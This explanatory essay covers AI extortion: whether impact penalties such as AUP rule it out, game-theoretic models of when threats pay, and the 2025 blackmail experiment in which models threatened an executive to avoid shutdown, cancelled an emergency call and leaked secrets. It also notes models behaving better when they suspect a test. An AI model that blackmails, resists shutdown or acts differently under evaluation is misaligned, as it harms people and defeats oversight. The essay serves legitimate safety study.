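# Extortion and deliberate suffering as means to an AI's goals, and whether impact measures or other safeguards can exclude them

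## What would it mean for an AI to use extortion, and what is an impact measure?

Extortion is the use of a threat to obtain something, and the goal behind it can be ordinary. For example, a manufacturer might tell an AI system to secure a contract with a parts supplier. The AI could spend months studying the supplier's costs, drafting terms, answering objections and revising the price. Or it could send the supplier's sales director a single message saying that her children will be harmed unless she signs by Friday. The AI has no interest in the children and would threaten them only because that takes less work than negotiating.

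Some AI safety researchers have proposed a safeguard called an impact measure, which scores how much an action changes the world. Designers can then subtract that score, as a penalty, from the reward the AI gets for its task. The worry is that an extortion threat might receive only a small penalty, because sending a message changes very little.

### Threats and offers

A threat is an announcement that the threatener will make the target worse off than they would otherwise have been unless they comply with a demand. The target is whoever the demand is addressed to, which could be a person or another AI system. In the example, the target is the sales director and the AI demands a signature. Her children are third parties who would suffer if the AI carried out the threat. The threat puts pressure on her only because she cares about them. Blackmail is extortion in which the threatener threatens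 to reveal information.

Offers are conditional too. "Sign by Friday and we will pay ten percent above your list price" has the same grammar as the message about the children. But refusing the offer leaves the director where she was before, while refusing the threat leaves her worse off. "Where she was before" is the baseline, the course of events against which we measure the proposal's effect on her.

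Only the baseline, meaning what would have happened without the proposal, distinguishes extortion from trade. The essay *Factors of extortion scenarios* points out that extortion has the same payoff structure as bargaining over gains from trade. In both cases the two sides do better by agreeing than by failing to agree, and they dispute only the terms.

Philosophers have found it hard to say what separates a threat from an offer. Much of the modern debate goes back to a 1969 essay by Robert Nozick. *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* uses a back-alley robbery to illustrate the approach that followed. The passerby's situation before the gunman appears is the baseline, and the test is whether his demand leaves her worse off than that. The baseline might include her expectation of keeping her money or her right to keep it. The choice doesn't matter here, but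 it does in one of Nozick's own cases. A slave owner who beats a slave every day proposes to skip tomorrow's beating in return for some task. This is an offer compared with what normally happens, but a threat compared with how people ought to treat each other. Nozick chose between the two by asking which course of events the slave would prefer, and so called it a threat. Ransomware raises the same problem. Once the software has locked a hospital's files, the ransom note reads like an offer to unlock them, and it looks like extortion only if we set the baseline before the attack.

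*Coercion* (2026), a handout for a university ethics course, gives Harry Frankfurt's objection to using the normal course of events as the baseline. A merchant who raises his prices makes his customers worse off than before, but he has only made them a worse offer. Frankfurt proposed a "subtraction baseline" instead, which leaves out the proposer's own contribution. For an AI, this is close to what would happen if the AI did nothing, which many impact measures also use as their baseline.

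The do-nothing baseline is convenient, but it counts some lawful demands as threats. Suppose an AI that handles billing sends a customer a lawful notice saying it will add the late fee in their contract unless they pay this month. A customer who ignores the notice ends up worse off than if the AI had done nothing, so by this test the notice is a threat, though most people would not want to forbid it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* observes that few people think coercion is always unjustified, since no society seems able to function without some authorised use of it. A safeguard that blocked every threat would also block some ordinary business.

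The same article contains an older idea that helps explain why threats take little effort. Aquinas distinguished dragging a man somewhere by force from frightening him into going, and held that only the frightened man acts voluntarily. Whether or not he was right about responsibility, the distinction shows that a threat works through the target's own decision. The AI only has to write to the sales director, and she herself signs the contract, justifies it to her colleagues, and makes sure the parts are shipped.

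### Suffering as a means

An AI could cause suffering without extorting anyone, and a safeguard against one way of causing suffering may not work against another. The suffering could be a by-product. For example, an AI that runs a chemical plant might poison a river because nothing in its goal refers to the town downstream. It would produce just as much if the town were empty. Suffering could also be the goal itself, if someone built an AI to pursue it or if an error reversed the sign of a goal that was meant to reduce it.

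An AI that uses extortion causes or threatens suffering on purpose, but only to make the victim or someone else act. It needs no malice, and it would usually rather not carry out the threat, because doing so takes effort and is unnecessary if the target gives in. People get hurt when the target refuses and the AI follows through, or earlier, when the AI hurts someone to show that it is serious.

The chemical plant's AI does damage by accident, because it takes no account of what people care about, but an extorting AI needs to know exactly what people care about so that it can choose what to threaten. A better model of human values would make it better at extortion, unless it also acted on those values.

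An AI could also cause suffering in minds that it simulates in the course of its own reasoning, which is called mindcrime. A powerful enough AI trying to predict how the sales director will respond might run a model of her so detailed that the model itself felt fear. Extortion requires a threat that reaches somebody, but this suffering happens inside the AI's computation, with no demand or audience, and is typically a by-product of thinking. Mindcrime also falls outside many of the formal models that researchers use for impact measures, because those models treat the agent's reasoning as separate from the world it acts on, so nothing in the reasoning can count as impact. The two problems overlap if an AI creates simulated minds and threatens to torment them unless someone complies. This would be extortion, with the simulated minds as third parties.

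### The general form of an impact measure

People may fail to give a powerful AI the right goal, and impact measures are meant to make that failure survivable. They limit how much the AI can change the world, and so how much damage it can do with a bad goal. *Alignment Newsletter 23*, a 2018 digest of AI safety research, describes an impact measure as a second level of safety in case the attempt to align the AI's values with people's fails.

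In *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) also hope that "change little" will be easier to instil in an AI than the full range of human values. They illustrate the aim with a puzzle from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk: get an AI to put two strawberries, identical down to the cellular level, on a plate and do nothing else. Making the strawberries is far beyond present technology, so the AI must be very capable. The impact measure is meant to stop it from doing anything else.

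In its general form the proposal is a subtraction:

score of an action = task reward − λ × D(the world after the action, the baseline world)

D measures how far apart the two worlds are, and λ (lambda) is a weight that the designer chooses. If λ is zero, the AI pursues its task with no penalty for impact, and if λ is very high, the penalty outweighs the benefit of any action, so the AI does nothing. Any useful value lies in between. To compute the score, the AI needs a baseline, a measure of deviation from it, and a model that predicts the effects of its actions. Naiff and Goel discuss the difficulties with each.

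The obvious baseline is the world as it was when someone switched the AI on. But the world changes anyway, so an AI penalized for every difference from that starting point has a reason to stop other people from changing things. Designers can instead compare with a world in which the AI never acted. That removes the incentive to interfere, but it gives an AI that has already done something large a reason to undo it, even if people have since come to depend on it. A later proposal compares each action with doing nothing from that moment on. This avoids both problems, though doing nothing is not always neutral, since a self-driving car that does nothing as it enters a bend will crash. The comparison also has to extend far enough into the future to include delayed effects. In the contract example, a forecast that stopped on Thursday would miss whatever the AI does to the children after Friday's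 deadline.

Measuring deviation is even harder. Every action rearranges a huge number of atoms, so a raw count of physical differences is useless, even if it includes only large objects. Naiff and Goel repeat an argument in which an AI calculates that its actions have moved the Earth very slightly, which will shift the orbits of the planets over a billion years. Measured by displaced mass, killing every human would be trivial by comparison. One remedy is to track a very long list of features that people might care about, including details as specific as the air pressure in Dhaka. Other measures are based on whether the AI could still get back to states that were reachable before it acted or, in attainable utility preservation (AUP), on how much the action changes the AI's ability to achieve a set of goals other than its task.

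Naiff and Goel conclude from the orbit argument that an impact measure has to include some information about what matters to humans. Alex Turner, who devised AUP, wanted to avoid that. If the measure is there in case the AI learns human values badly, a measure built on learned human values will probably fail at the same time. He therefore asked for measures to be value-agnostic, or value-neutral, meaning that they can be computed without information about what people care about. This requirement matters for extortion, since the message to the sales director is terrible because of what it means to her, though as a physical event it hardly differs from a birthday greeting.

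Lifting a finger now may disturb the weather, delay a conception by a few seconds, and so change who is born and much of later history. A sensible penalty should not count such effects, so Naiff and Goel suggest counting only the effects that the AI can predict. Nearly all the relevant effects of a threat depend on other people's decisions, so the AI's prediction model has to forecast those decisions.

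### How the question arose

In 2018 Turner (TurnTrout online) published *Impact Measure Desiderata*, a list of properties that a good impact measure should have. *Alignment Newsletter 23* generally approved of the list but doubted that anyone could satisfy it while staying neutral about values. Its example was AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at the board game Go. If people had prized human superiority at games above almost everything else, building AlphaGo would have been a catastrophe. It is hard to see how a value-neutral measure could distinguish that situation from the actual one.

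Turner replied in the comments under his post that a low-impact AI could beat people at a game and still leave them able to win again, for instance by switching the AI off. He argued that real catastrophes destroy people's ability to achieve their goals, so an impact measure works if people can recover from what the AI does.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for early work on digital currency and decision theory, replied that some goals, once violated, can no longer be achieved. For example, people might want never to cause even one instance of extreme suffering, including simulated suffering. Turner granted that impact measures do nothing about mindcrime, which he regarded as a separate problem, but doubted that people hold the goal in that absolute form. He thought they want as little extreme suffering as possible, and that a world where some has already occurred is not permanently ruined.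 Dai answered that people might still want to avoid being responsible for it, and that a superintelligent AI could cause suffering far worse than anything in history. He then asked whether an impact measure could do anything about a case other than mindcrime, in which an AI deliberately causes extreme suffering as part of a bargaining or extortion scheme.

Turner answered, "I think so," and gave two reasons, both about AUP. An AUP agent would have restrained ambitions because the penalty limits how hard it tries to affect the physical world. It would also avoid anything that substantially changed its chance of being shut down, and extortion would do that because its victims have to know about it.

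Dai was not satisfied with either reason. Dai argued that causing extreme suffering might take very little physical activity, less than the ordinary work of reaching the goal, and that extortion might be the lowest-impact route to some goals. The AI could also guard against discovery by extorting people who have no power to shut it down and demanding their silence. Turner doubted that such schemes would get past the penalty, and added a third reason, that AUP penalises any power the AI gains through extortion. He cited no experiment or proof for any of the three.

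A made-up example shows the problem Dai's first point would create if it held. Suppose the contract is worth 10, and the measure rates the months of work at 4 and the threatening message at 1. With a penalty weight of λ, honest work scores 10 − 4λ, the threat scores 10 − λ, and doing nothing scores 0. Honest work is no longer worthwhile once λ passes 2.5, but the threat stays worthwhile until λ reaches 10. A designer who raised λ out of caution would therefore pass through a wide range in which the threat was the only worthwhile option. This result depends on the ratings of 4 and 1, and Turner in effect argues that AUP would rate the message much higher than 1.

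Dai also asked which of the listed desiderata covered the scenario, and what should be added if none did. Turner was unsure that the list should cover it. He regarded this kind of extortion as a temporary bad event, and saw preventing such events as a bonus rather than the main purpose of an impact measure. Dai objected that most people think of impact measures as a way to avoid bad side effects, and that a bad side effect is still bad if it ends. *Four Ways An Impact Measure Could Help Alignment* gives Turner some support, arguing that impact penalties are meant to prevent catastrophic actions and that some critics fault them for missing aims they never had. This is a fair defence of the research, but it would not reassure anyone who had planned to rely on the penalty alone.

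Turner said he was working on a long series of posts to explain his intuitions. In a 2019 comment on Matthew Barnett's *Understanding Recent Impact Measures*, he no longer treated the list as the guide for the field. No one in the original thread directly answered Dai's question about which desideratum would rule out extortion.

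## When would a threat be an AI's best route to its goal?

An AI that cares only about its task has reason to make a threat when the threat is worth more to it than honest work. A small model shows what that depends on. Take the AI that has to secure a parts contract. It gains g if the sales director concedes, and it puts the chance of that at p. If she refuses, it carries out the threat with probability q, which costs it c and hurts her children by h. She weighs the cost of signing against the harm she expects if she refuses, so she signs when signing costs her less than q × h. To the AI, the threat is worth

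p·g − (1 − p)·q·c − expected retaliation

and the AI does better to make it if this is more than the honest route is worth.

With made-up numbers, the model has g = 100, c = 20, p = 0.8, q = 0.5 and h = 1000. The director should sign if her loss from signing is less than qh = 500. Suppose that loss is 300, because she may lose her job for signing. The AI still can't be sure she will sign, so p is 0.8 rather than 1. She might take the message for a hoax, and if she puts the chance of follow-through at 0.2, her expected loss from refusing is only 200, so she refuses.

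The threat brings in 80 on average, and carrying it out reduces that by an average of 2 (0.2 × 0.5 × 20), so the threat is worth 78 to the AI before retaliation. The AI hurts the children in 10% of cases, so the expected harm is 100. (The AI's gains and the children's suffering are on different scales, so one can't be subtracted from the other.) Honest negotiation would be worth 60 if it won the contract nine times out of ten and used up 30 in effort. The threat is then the better route unless the AI expects to lose more than 18 to retaliation.

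The harm h isn't in the AI's calculation. It matters to the AI only because a worse threat raises p, the chance that the director signs. An AI that is indifferent to the children therefore has reason to threaten something terrible, as long as the worse threat is just as believable and doesn't raise c, the AI's loss from carrying it out. The size of c doesn't matter much either. If c were 200 instead of 20, the threat would still be worth 60. With c at 20, the AI would break even if the director gave in only one time in eleven, and at that rate it would hurt the children in about 45% of cases.

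### Where the suffering comes from

*Commitment and Extortion* (Harrenstein, Brandt and Fischer, 2007) points out that a threatener whose threat succeeds never has to carry it out, whereas people make promises intending to keep them. The AI would therefore have to pay for an offer that works, while its losses from a threat come when the threat fails. If it offered the director a bonus of 50 and the director accepted 80% of the time, the AI would pay 40 on average, compared with an average loss of 2 from the threat.

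A successful threat also leaves almost no physical trace. The parts ship much as they would have after an honest negotiation, and most of the evidence of what the director went through is in her mind.

In addition to carrying out refused threats, a threatener may do harm in advance to be believed. A kidnapper might cut off a hostage's toe and threaten to cut off another. An AI could therefore cause more suffering by making its threats more effective. Suppose it first does a tenth of the threatened harm, which subtracts 2 from the threat's value to the AI but raises the chance of a signature from 0.8 to 0.95. The threat is now worth 92.5 instead of 78. The AI carries out the threat in only 2.5% of cases, but the expected harm still rises from 100 to 125, and 100 of that is now certain.

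Threats can fail even when both sides would rather avoid the threatened outcome. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020), a research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk, discusses the same puzzle about war, drawing on the standard explanations from the political scientist James Fearon. Rational opponents may fight because they can't bind themselves to a settlement, because each has private information and a reason to misrepresent it, or because they can't divide what they are fighting over. Clifton considers the first two causes more plausible, since opponents could settle an indivisible dispute with a lottery weighted by each side's chance of winning. Private information is enough to make the contract threat go wrong, because the director has reason to seem more stubborn than she is and the AI has reason to seem more ruthless than it is, so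 each may misjudge the other.

### Making a threat believable

The director also has a good reason to doubt the threat. Once she has refused, hurting her children would gain the AI nothing and leave it 20 worse off. *Extortion and trade negotiations*, a post on a forum for AI alignment research, includes the same feature in its diagram of extortion, where carrying out the threat leaves the extorter worse off than dropping it or never having made it.

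Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, a lecture first given in 1959, describes this as a built-in implausibility and lists four ways around it. The threatener can bind himself irrevocably, stake something he would lose by backing down, leave the victim unsure what the threatener's rational choice would be, or appear irrational. Ellsberg adds that some threateners, such as Hitler, really are irrational. He regards successful blackmail as more an art than a matter of logic, because it depends on how each side estimates the risks.

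A game from Harrenstein and colleagues shows what a player can achieve by making a binding commitment. One player, Row, chooses a row and the other chooses a column. Each cell lists Row's payoff first.

| | Column plays left | Column plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays top | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Row plays bottom | 1, 3 | 3, 1 |

Column does better by playing left whatever Row does, so Row expects left and plays top, and each of them gets 2. Now suppose Column can make a binding commitment to play right if Row plays top, and left otherwise. Row would then get 0 from top and 1 from bottom, so Row plays bottom and Column gets 3. Without the commitment, Row could safely play top, because Column would then get 2 from left and 0 from right, and would choose left.

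The same paper proves that committing first never hurts a player in a two-player game of this kind, but committing first can hurt when there are three. In one of the paper's examples, two players have identical interests, and both end up with less if the one who is badly placed to threaten the third player commits first. The paper also proves that every game has an efficient extortion, meaning one whose outcome nobody could improve on without making someone else worse off. But it assumes that commitments are absolutely binding and that players make them in a fixed order. Nobody has to carry out a threat in this idealised setting because everyone knows what the others have committed to and acts accordingly, whereas the director doesn't know what the AI has committed to.

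The economist Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, argued that the power to constrain an opponent may depend on the power to bind oneself. In his example, a buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. He makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him more than $21,000 in total, so a seller who can see the bet has to take $16,000 or keep the house. The seller might still pay the third party to cancel the bet, so the tactic works best if the third party is hard to reach. A negotiating agent whose instructions nobody can change in time has the same advantage. Weakness can also help by making a threat easier to believe. A man who says he will stab himself on the porch unless he gets $10 is more likely to get it if his eyes are bloodshot, because he then seems more likely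 to do it.

An AI could fit several of these descriptions. It may be acting on instructions that it can't change, and Harrenstein and colleagues note that being unable to reprogram a software agent on the fly is a form of commitment. It may also be hard to predict, like the man with the bloodshot eyes, because the director can't easily tell whether it would do something pointless and cruel just because it had said it would.

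Reputation is harder for an AI to use in secret. Schelling calls reputation a potent means of commitment, and sometimes the only one, but it requires other people to learn what the threatener demanded and how the matter ended. Wei Dai imagined an AI that extorts people and demands their silence. Such an AI would give up the chance to build a reputation for ruthlessness, and would have to convince each victim in some other way.

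Two sides can also commit themselves to incompatible demands. In Schelling's example, two people bargain by letter and each letter binds its writer once signed, so both may sign incompatible demands before either letter arrives. Clifton fears a similar "commitment race" between AI systems, in which each side hurries to bind itself before the other does. The usual illustration is two drivers speeding towards each other, each with a reason to throw out the steering wheel first. Letting the two sides watch each other might help, because one could spot a dangerous commitment before it was final. It might also make things worse, because a driver gains from throwing out the wheel only if the other driver can see it.

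Stronger commitment can raise or lower the expected suffering per threat. If the AI in the contract example binds itself completely, q rises to 1. Expected harm then falls from 100 to 50 if this persuades nearly everyone, raising p to 0.95, but doubles to 200 if it persuades nobody new. When commitment makes threats more profitable, though, an AI has reason to make more of them, so total harm could rise even if each threat became less likely to be carried out.

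### Which threats are feasible

Tobias Baumann's *Factors of extortion scenarios* gives three rough conditions that must all hold to some degree for extortion to work well. The threatener must have a lot to gain compared with what it could lose. The target must have little to gain by holding out compared with what it could lose. Carrying out the threat must hurt the target far more than it hurts the threatener.

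He illustrates them with Alice and Bob, who have $10,000 each. Alice has a button that destroys all of Bob's money but costs her $500 to press, and she demands $1,000 not to press it. She could gain twice what she could lose, and pressing the button would cost Bob twenty times as much as it costs her. If she always presses it when he refuses, she breaks even if he pays one time in three.

Baumann then gives Bob a button too, which destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of Bob's. Bob is certain to press it if Alice presses hers. Pressing her button would now cost Alice a total of $2,500 and Bob $11,000. Her possible gain is 40% of her possible loss, so she needs Bob to pay about 71% of the time to break even. The threat looks much less attractive to Alice, even though the demand is the same and Bob would lose slightly more.

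These conditions help explain why third parties make useful hostages. The target has to stay able to do what the threatener demands, and a sales director who is in hospital can't sign a contract. An AI can make her children suffer without making her less able to comply. They are also less able to retaliate than she is, and the AI can choose whichever loved one is easiest to reach, which keeps c low while h stays high.

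The best hostage for an extortionist is someone the target cares about and other powerful people don't. *Factors of extortion scenarios* argues that a threat against something many people value may unite them in retaliation, while a threat against something few people value may leave most people indifferent. Digital minds might one day make suitable hostages, because few people might defend them. Nobody has settled whether a computer program can suffer, but if one can, an AI could create hostages without capturing anyone and make thousands of copies of them. The threat would still work only on a target who believed that the programs could suffer and cared about it.

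### How AI could change the terms

Clifton expects advanced AI to change how credibly agents can commit, how easily they can modify themselves or build successors, and how accurately they can model one another. Each could affect the contract threat. The AI might give the job of carrying out the threat to a program that nobody can stop, which would raise q. It might also predict which of several sales directors is most likely to give in and threaten only her, which could make extortion more profitable and less visible. If it found one with p = 0.99, the threat would be worth 98.9 and the expected harm would be only 5.

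Prediction might also protect people. Suppose the AI can accurately predict what the director will do, but she can't predict what the AI will do. If she has firmly decided never to give in, the AI will see that and have no reason to threaten her. *Factors of extortion scenarios* reports an argument that the worse predictor has the advantage because the better predictor can verify its commitments. But the essay finds it just as plausible that the threatener commits first and the target gives in when both sides can predict each other, and it leaves the question open.

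*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey of what could go wrong when AI systems interact, describes practical means of extortion. AI surveillance could uncover private information to use for blackmail. An attacker could hack an AI system that works for someone and threaten to cut off its resources. According to the survey, this kind of extortion is likely to become easier and more widespread, and perhaps harder to detect, if AI improves cyberattacks faster than defences. In terms of the model, surveillance helps the AI find what to threaten, and cyber capability makes the threat easier to carry out.

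Credible promises can help an extorter as well. The same survey notes that victims of ransomware have more reason to pay if the hacker can commit to restoring their files. Without that commitment, they might pay and still lose the files. The director has a similar worry that the AI will make further demands after the first signature.

Automated commitments also carry a risk of mistakes. The Soviet Union built a system called Dead Hand to guarantee a nuclear launch if its leaders were incapacitated, and there was little chance of stopping it once it was triggered. During the Iraq war in 2003, an automated American missile defence system shot down a British plane, killing both people aboard. Its operators had a minute to override it but trusted it instead. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* uses both cases to show why a commitment may be credible only to the extent that no human can intervene,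 which also makes errors hard to correct. If an extorting AI had handed its threat to an automatic system, that system could hurt the children by mistake, even after the director had signed.

### The case that threats rarely pay

Most successful people and companies get what they want without threatening to hurt anyone, for self-interested as well as moral reasons. Carrying out a threat only leaves the threatener worse off. Clifton compares it to going to war, since the threatener uses up resources to do the harm and may also face retaliation or legal action. Trade gives both sides a reason to deal again and makes others more willing to deal, while anyone who hears of a threat learns that the threatener is dangerous.

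Lost cooperation can easily outweigh the gain from a threat. If the supplier would have signed four more contracts, each worth 25 to the AI, and the threat ends the relationship, the AI loses 100 by making a threat worth 78. The target may also pretend to comply. The director could sign and then secretly arrange for the parts to arrive late or faulty. She may also refuse even a minor demand, because giving in could encourage others to threaten her. *Factors of extortion scenarios* expects threats to damage the threatener's reputation in most cases, and suggests that retaliation, including prosecution, may be one of the main reasons extortion is fairly rare in human society.

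An AI might try to benefit from a reputation for always carrying out its threats. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* argues that this probably wouldn't work often, because the AI would have to use its own resources to carry out the threats and then escape punishment for them.

A capable AI could also persuade the director that the contract is good for her company, forge an email in which her boss approves the price, or bluff by making a threat it never intends to carry out. In the model, the bluff is worth 80, slightly more than the sincere threat, if the director can't tell the difference. An AI that lies well therefore has little reason to hurt anyone over a single contract. It would still be unsafe, since forgery and bluffing are harmful too, but these alternatives weaken the case for expecting deliberate suffering.

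This argument is strong when the AI has to deal with the same people again, when they can identify it and retaliate, and when it can get what it needs by payment or persuasion. The argument is much weaker when people won't sell at any price. *Factors of extortion scenarios* describes a scenario in which an AI needs internet access to take over the world and asks Bob, an engineer on the project, to connect it. No honest offer is likely to persuade him, so the AI says that if he refuses, it will look for another way out and kill him if it succeeds. It has a lot to gain and little to lose, and it won't need Bob's goodwill afterwards.

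Even here the threat has weaknesses. Once the AI has taken over, it has no reason to kill Bob, so he may not believe the threat. The AI also can't easily prove its resolve by carrying out part of the threat now, because the threat is about what it will do later. If Bob can destroy the AI, the threat fails. Baumann suspects that a superintelligent AI could get most people to give in if nobody had prepared for the situation. That is a guess about an imagined case, but the case shows how much a threat's success depends on whether the target can retaliate.

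Retaliation also has to reduce something that the AI's objective counts, or it won't deter the AI. If designers score the AI only on whether the supplier signs this contract, its score will stay the same even if the manufacturer loses the four later contracts, faces a lawsuit and loses every supplier it has. The usual reasons against extortion deter people because people have to live with the consequences. When an AI has a narrow objective, those consequences may fall only on the company that runs it, so a threat can be the AI's best route to its goal even when it is terrible for the company.

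## Do today's AI models make threats, and does training stop them?

In simulations, several leading AI models have blackmailed an executive without being told to. Anthropic's newer Claude models almost never do so on the same test, though researchers have partly restored the behaviour in one of them. Outside simulations, AI agents have deceived people and publicly attacked a man who rejected an agent's work. In the two 2026 cases that come closest to extortion, the agents pressured people but don't appear to have threatened them.

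### The 2025 blackmail experiment

Anthropic published the best-known experiment, *Agentic Misalignment* by Aengus Lynch and colleagues, in June 2025. The legal scholar Peter Salib describes its setup in *AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself* (2025). The researchers put 16 leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other developers into a simulated company. They told each model that the company had bought it to work as an email agent, usually gave it a harmless goal such as promoting American industry, and let it read the company's email archive and send messages.

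The company was called Summit Bridge and the executive Kyle Johnson, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026). The model could learn from the emails that Johnson was about to shut it down and replace it, and that he was having an affair. In some versions, other emails showed that colleagues had tried and failed to change his mind about the shutdown.

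Claude Opus 4 blackmailed Johnson in 96% of runs. Across five models from five developers, the rates ranged from 79% to 96%. In one message, a Claude model warned Johnson that it would send details of his affair to "all relevant parties" if he went ahead with the wipe. It added, "Cancel the 5pm wipe, and this information remains confidential."

This is clearly a threat, because Johnson's secret would have stayed in the archive if the AI had done nothing. Johnson was also the person who could stop the replacement. The obvious way to retaliate against an AI is to shut it down, but Johnson had already decided to do that, so making the threat added little risk for the AI. The AI could make the threat with one email and carry it out with another.

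In their written reasoning, the models often described the affair as something they could use. GPT-4.5, in reasoning that the researchers had told it was private, wrote that its best move was to use Johnson's personal situation as leverage. The same reasoning weighed the risk of behaving unethically against the danger of being shut down. Salib argues that a court would see intent in such reasoning if a human had written it, though he accepts that a model's written reasoning may not reflect what drives its behaviour.

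The control runs are better evidence because they don't depend on what a model wrote about itself. When the researchers removed the threat of replacement, no model blackmailed anyone, so the models weren't simply using any secret they found.

Blackmail was still common in runs where the researchers gave the model no explicit goal and told it that its successor would share its goals entirely, so the blackmail didn't depend on a conflict between their goals. In one of these runs, Claude Opus 4 reasoned that it couldn't verify Johnson's assurance about its successor's priorities.

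In another version, Johnson was trapped in a server room that was running out of oxygen, and the model could cancel the automatic call for help. On average, the models cancelled it about 60% of the time. Claude Opus 4 did so in 65% of runs and DeepSeek-R1 in 94%, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 never did. The models that cancelled the call treated a man's death as a means to an end, but they weren't extorting him, because they didn't demand anything.

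The researchers also tested whether models would leak secrets when nobody was threatening to replace them. In this test, the company had turned against the goal it gave the model, and an apparent competitor asked for confidential plans. All 16 models leaked documents in at least some runs, from 4% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 99% or 100% for several others. A conflict over goals was therefore enough to produce misconduct.

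The experiment gives some support to Wei Dai's worry that an AI could turn to extortion when it's the easiest way to get what it wants. But none of the models was under an impact penalty, so the results don't show whether one would have deterred them. The models also didn't cause extreme suffering to extract a concession. The blackmail threatened to expose a man, and the death in the server room wasn't used to make anyone comply.

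### Was the experiment fair?

Critics of earlier experiments complained that the researchers had pushed models into behaving badly. In one experiment, the researchers told the model to pursue its goal at all costs and said that nothing else mattered. Salib points out that the researchers in the 2025 study pushed less hard, because they never told the models how much weight to give their goals.

Even so, three passages in the original instructions together encouraged the model to act on its own, though none mentioned blackmail. One gave the model a secret place to reason, another described independence from the user as a strength, and the last reminded the model to keep pursuing its goals. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) ran a modified version of the test without these passages.

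The scene also left the model with few options, because the emails about failed attempts to persuade Johnson made an honest appeal look hopeless. In terms of the contract example, the honest route was worth almost nothing, so even a threat with a modest chance of success would have looked better. Salib agrees that many models would probably have tried persuasion first without those emails, and that the results don't mean 96% of AI email agents will blackmail their managers. But he argues that companies replace AI systems all the time, so real systems will often face the same choice. That's only partly convincing, because an agent facing replacement will rarely find the decision-maker's secret in the same inbox, with a deadline that afternoon and apparently no other option.

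A member of Anthropic's alignment-science team, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), said the blackmail exercise was meant to give policymakers a result visceral enough to make the risk feel real. A dramatic scene chosen for that purpose can show that models are capable of blackmail, but it provides little evidence of how often they would blackmail people in ordinary work.

The models may also have been acting out a role. In *Teaching Claude Why*, a report from Anthropic, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) think that Claude read the instructions as the opening of a dramatic story and drew on how AIs behave in the stories it had learned from, many of them science fiction. In a related test, where the AI could sabotage cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved considerably worse when the AI in the scene had a name other than Claude, which suggests that its safety training was partly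 tied to the character called Claude.

This helps explain the behaviour, but the behaviour could still cause harm. An agent with a real email account could send the same message to a real executive, who would have the same reason to be frightened whether or not the model treated the situation as fiction.

Models may also behave differently when they suspect a test. In the 2025 study, researchers asked models to consider, before acting, whether they were in an evaluation. The models blackmailed less when they suspected the scene was fake. Salib concludes that AI systems may behave worse in the real world than in tests.

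A model that suspects it's being tested might behave well to pass, but it might also decide that nobody can be hurt and use that to excuse actions it would otherwise avoid. Khursheed and colleagues cite a 2026 incident in which a Claude model justified continuing to attack real computer systems by arguing that they were simulated.

### Training the behaviour away

Kutasov and colleagues considered several explanations for the blackmail in the Claude 4 models, including that Anthropic's training had accidentally rewarded bad behaviour or had left a gap. They concluded that a gap was largely responsible. Nearly all of the safety training consisted of conversations with a user, so it gave the models almost no practice in behaving well while using tools and working on their own.

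They then tried several ways to fill the gap. They gave Claude Sonnet 4 extra training and measured how often it misbehaved in three tests that gave it the chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research, or frame someone for a crime.

| Extra training | Average rate of misconduct |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples of an AI passing up a similar temptation | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also reasons about its values | about 3% |
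| A set of those examples almost three times as large | about 1% |
| Conversations advising users on ethical dilemmas | about 1% |

Showing the model examples of good behaviour made surprisingly little difference. The examples worked much better when the AI in them explained why it wouldn't take an opportunity to misbehave, instead of just ignoring it.

The advice conversations were even more efficient. The user faced the dilemma and the AI only gave advice, so the training looked quite unlike the tests. Yet it matched the largest set of examples with about one twenty-eighth as much text, and produced a model that did better on a broader assessment of its behaviour. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. When the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles, the misconduct rate was 19%.

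In one transcript after this training, a model in Johnson's company considered using the affair against him, reporting it to the leadership, raising concerns about the timetable, complying, and trying to persuade him. It rejected blackmail because using private information to coerce someone is wrong even for a good goal. It decided to accept the shutdown because the company had approved it through a legitimate process.

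The researchers also trained models on documents about Anthropic's principles and on fictional stories about well-behaved AIs. This reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't specifically about blackmail. In another experiment, the benefit of training on such documents lasted through further training that rewarded harmless behaviour.

Anthropic has used these methods on its own models. Kutasov and colleagues report that, on the *Agentic Misalignment* tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a blackmail rate near zero and Claude Opus 4.5 showed no misconduct. *Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic's shorter public post on the same work (quoted on the link blog skybrian), claims that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone on the test.

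The result for Sonnet 4.5 is less reassuring than it looks. Anthropic had trained it directly on invented scenes that resembled the test, and it still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Opus 4.5. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) also describes an experiment in which researchers suppressed the model's internal representations of being in a test, and its blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7%. That is far below Claude Opus 4's 96%, so the improvement is probably mostly real, but some of Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour seems to have depended on recognising the test.

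Opus 4.5 is better evidence, because Anthropic didn't train it on those invented scenes. But its training data might have included descriptions of the blackmail test, which had been public since June 2025. Anthropic is also reporting on its own products. Kutasov and colleagues say their audits can't rule out situations in which Opus 4.5 would choose to do something catastrophic.

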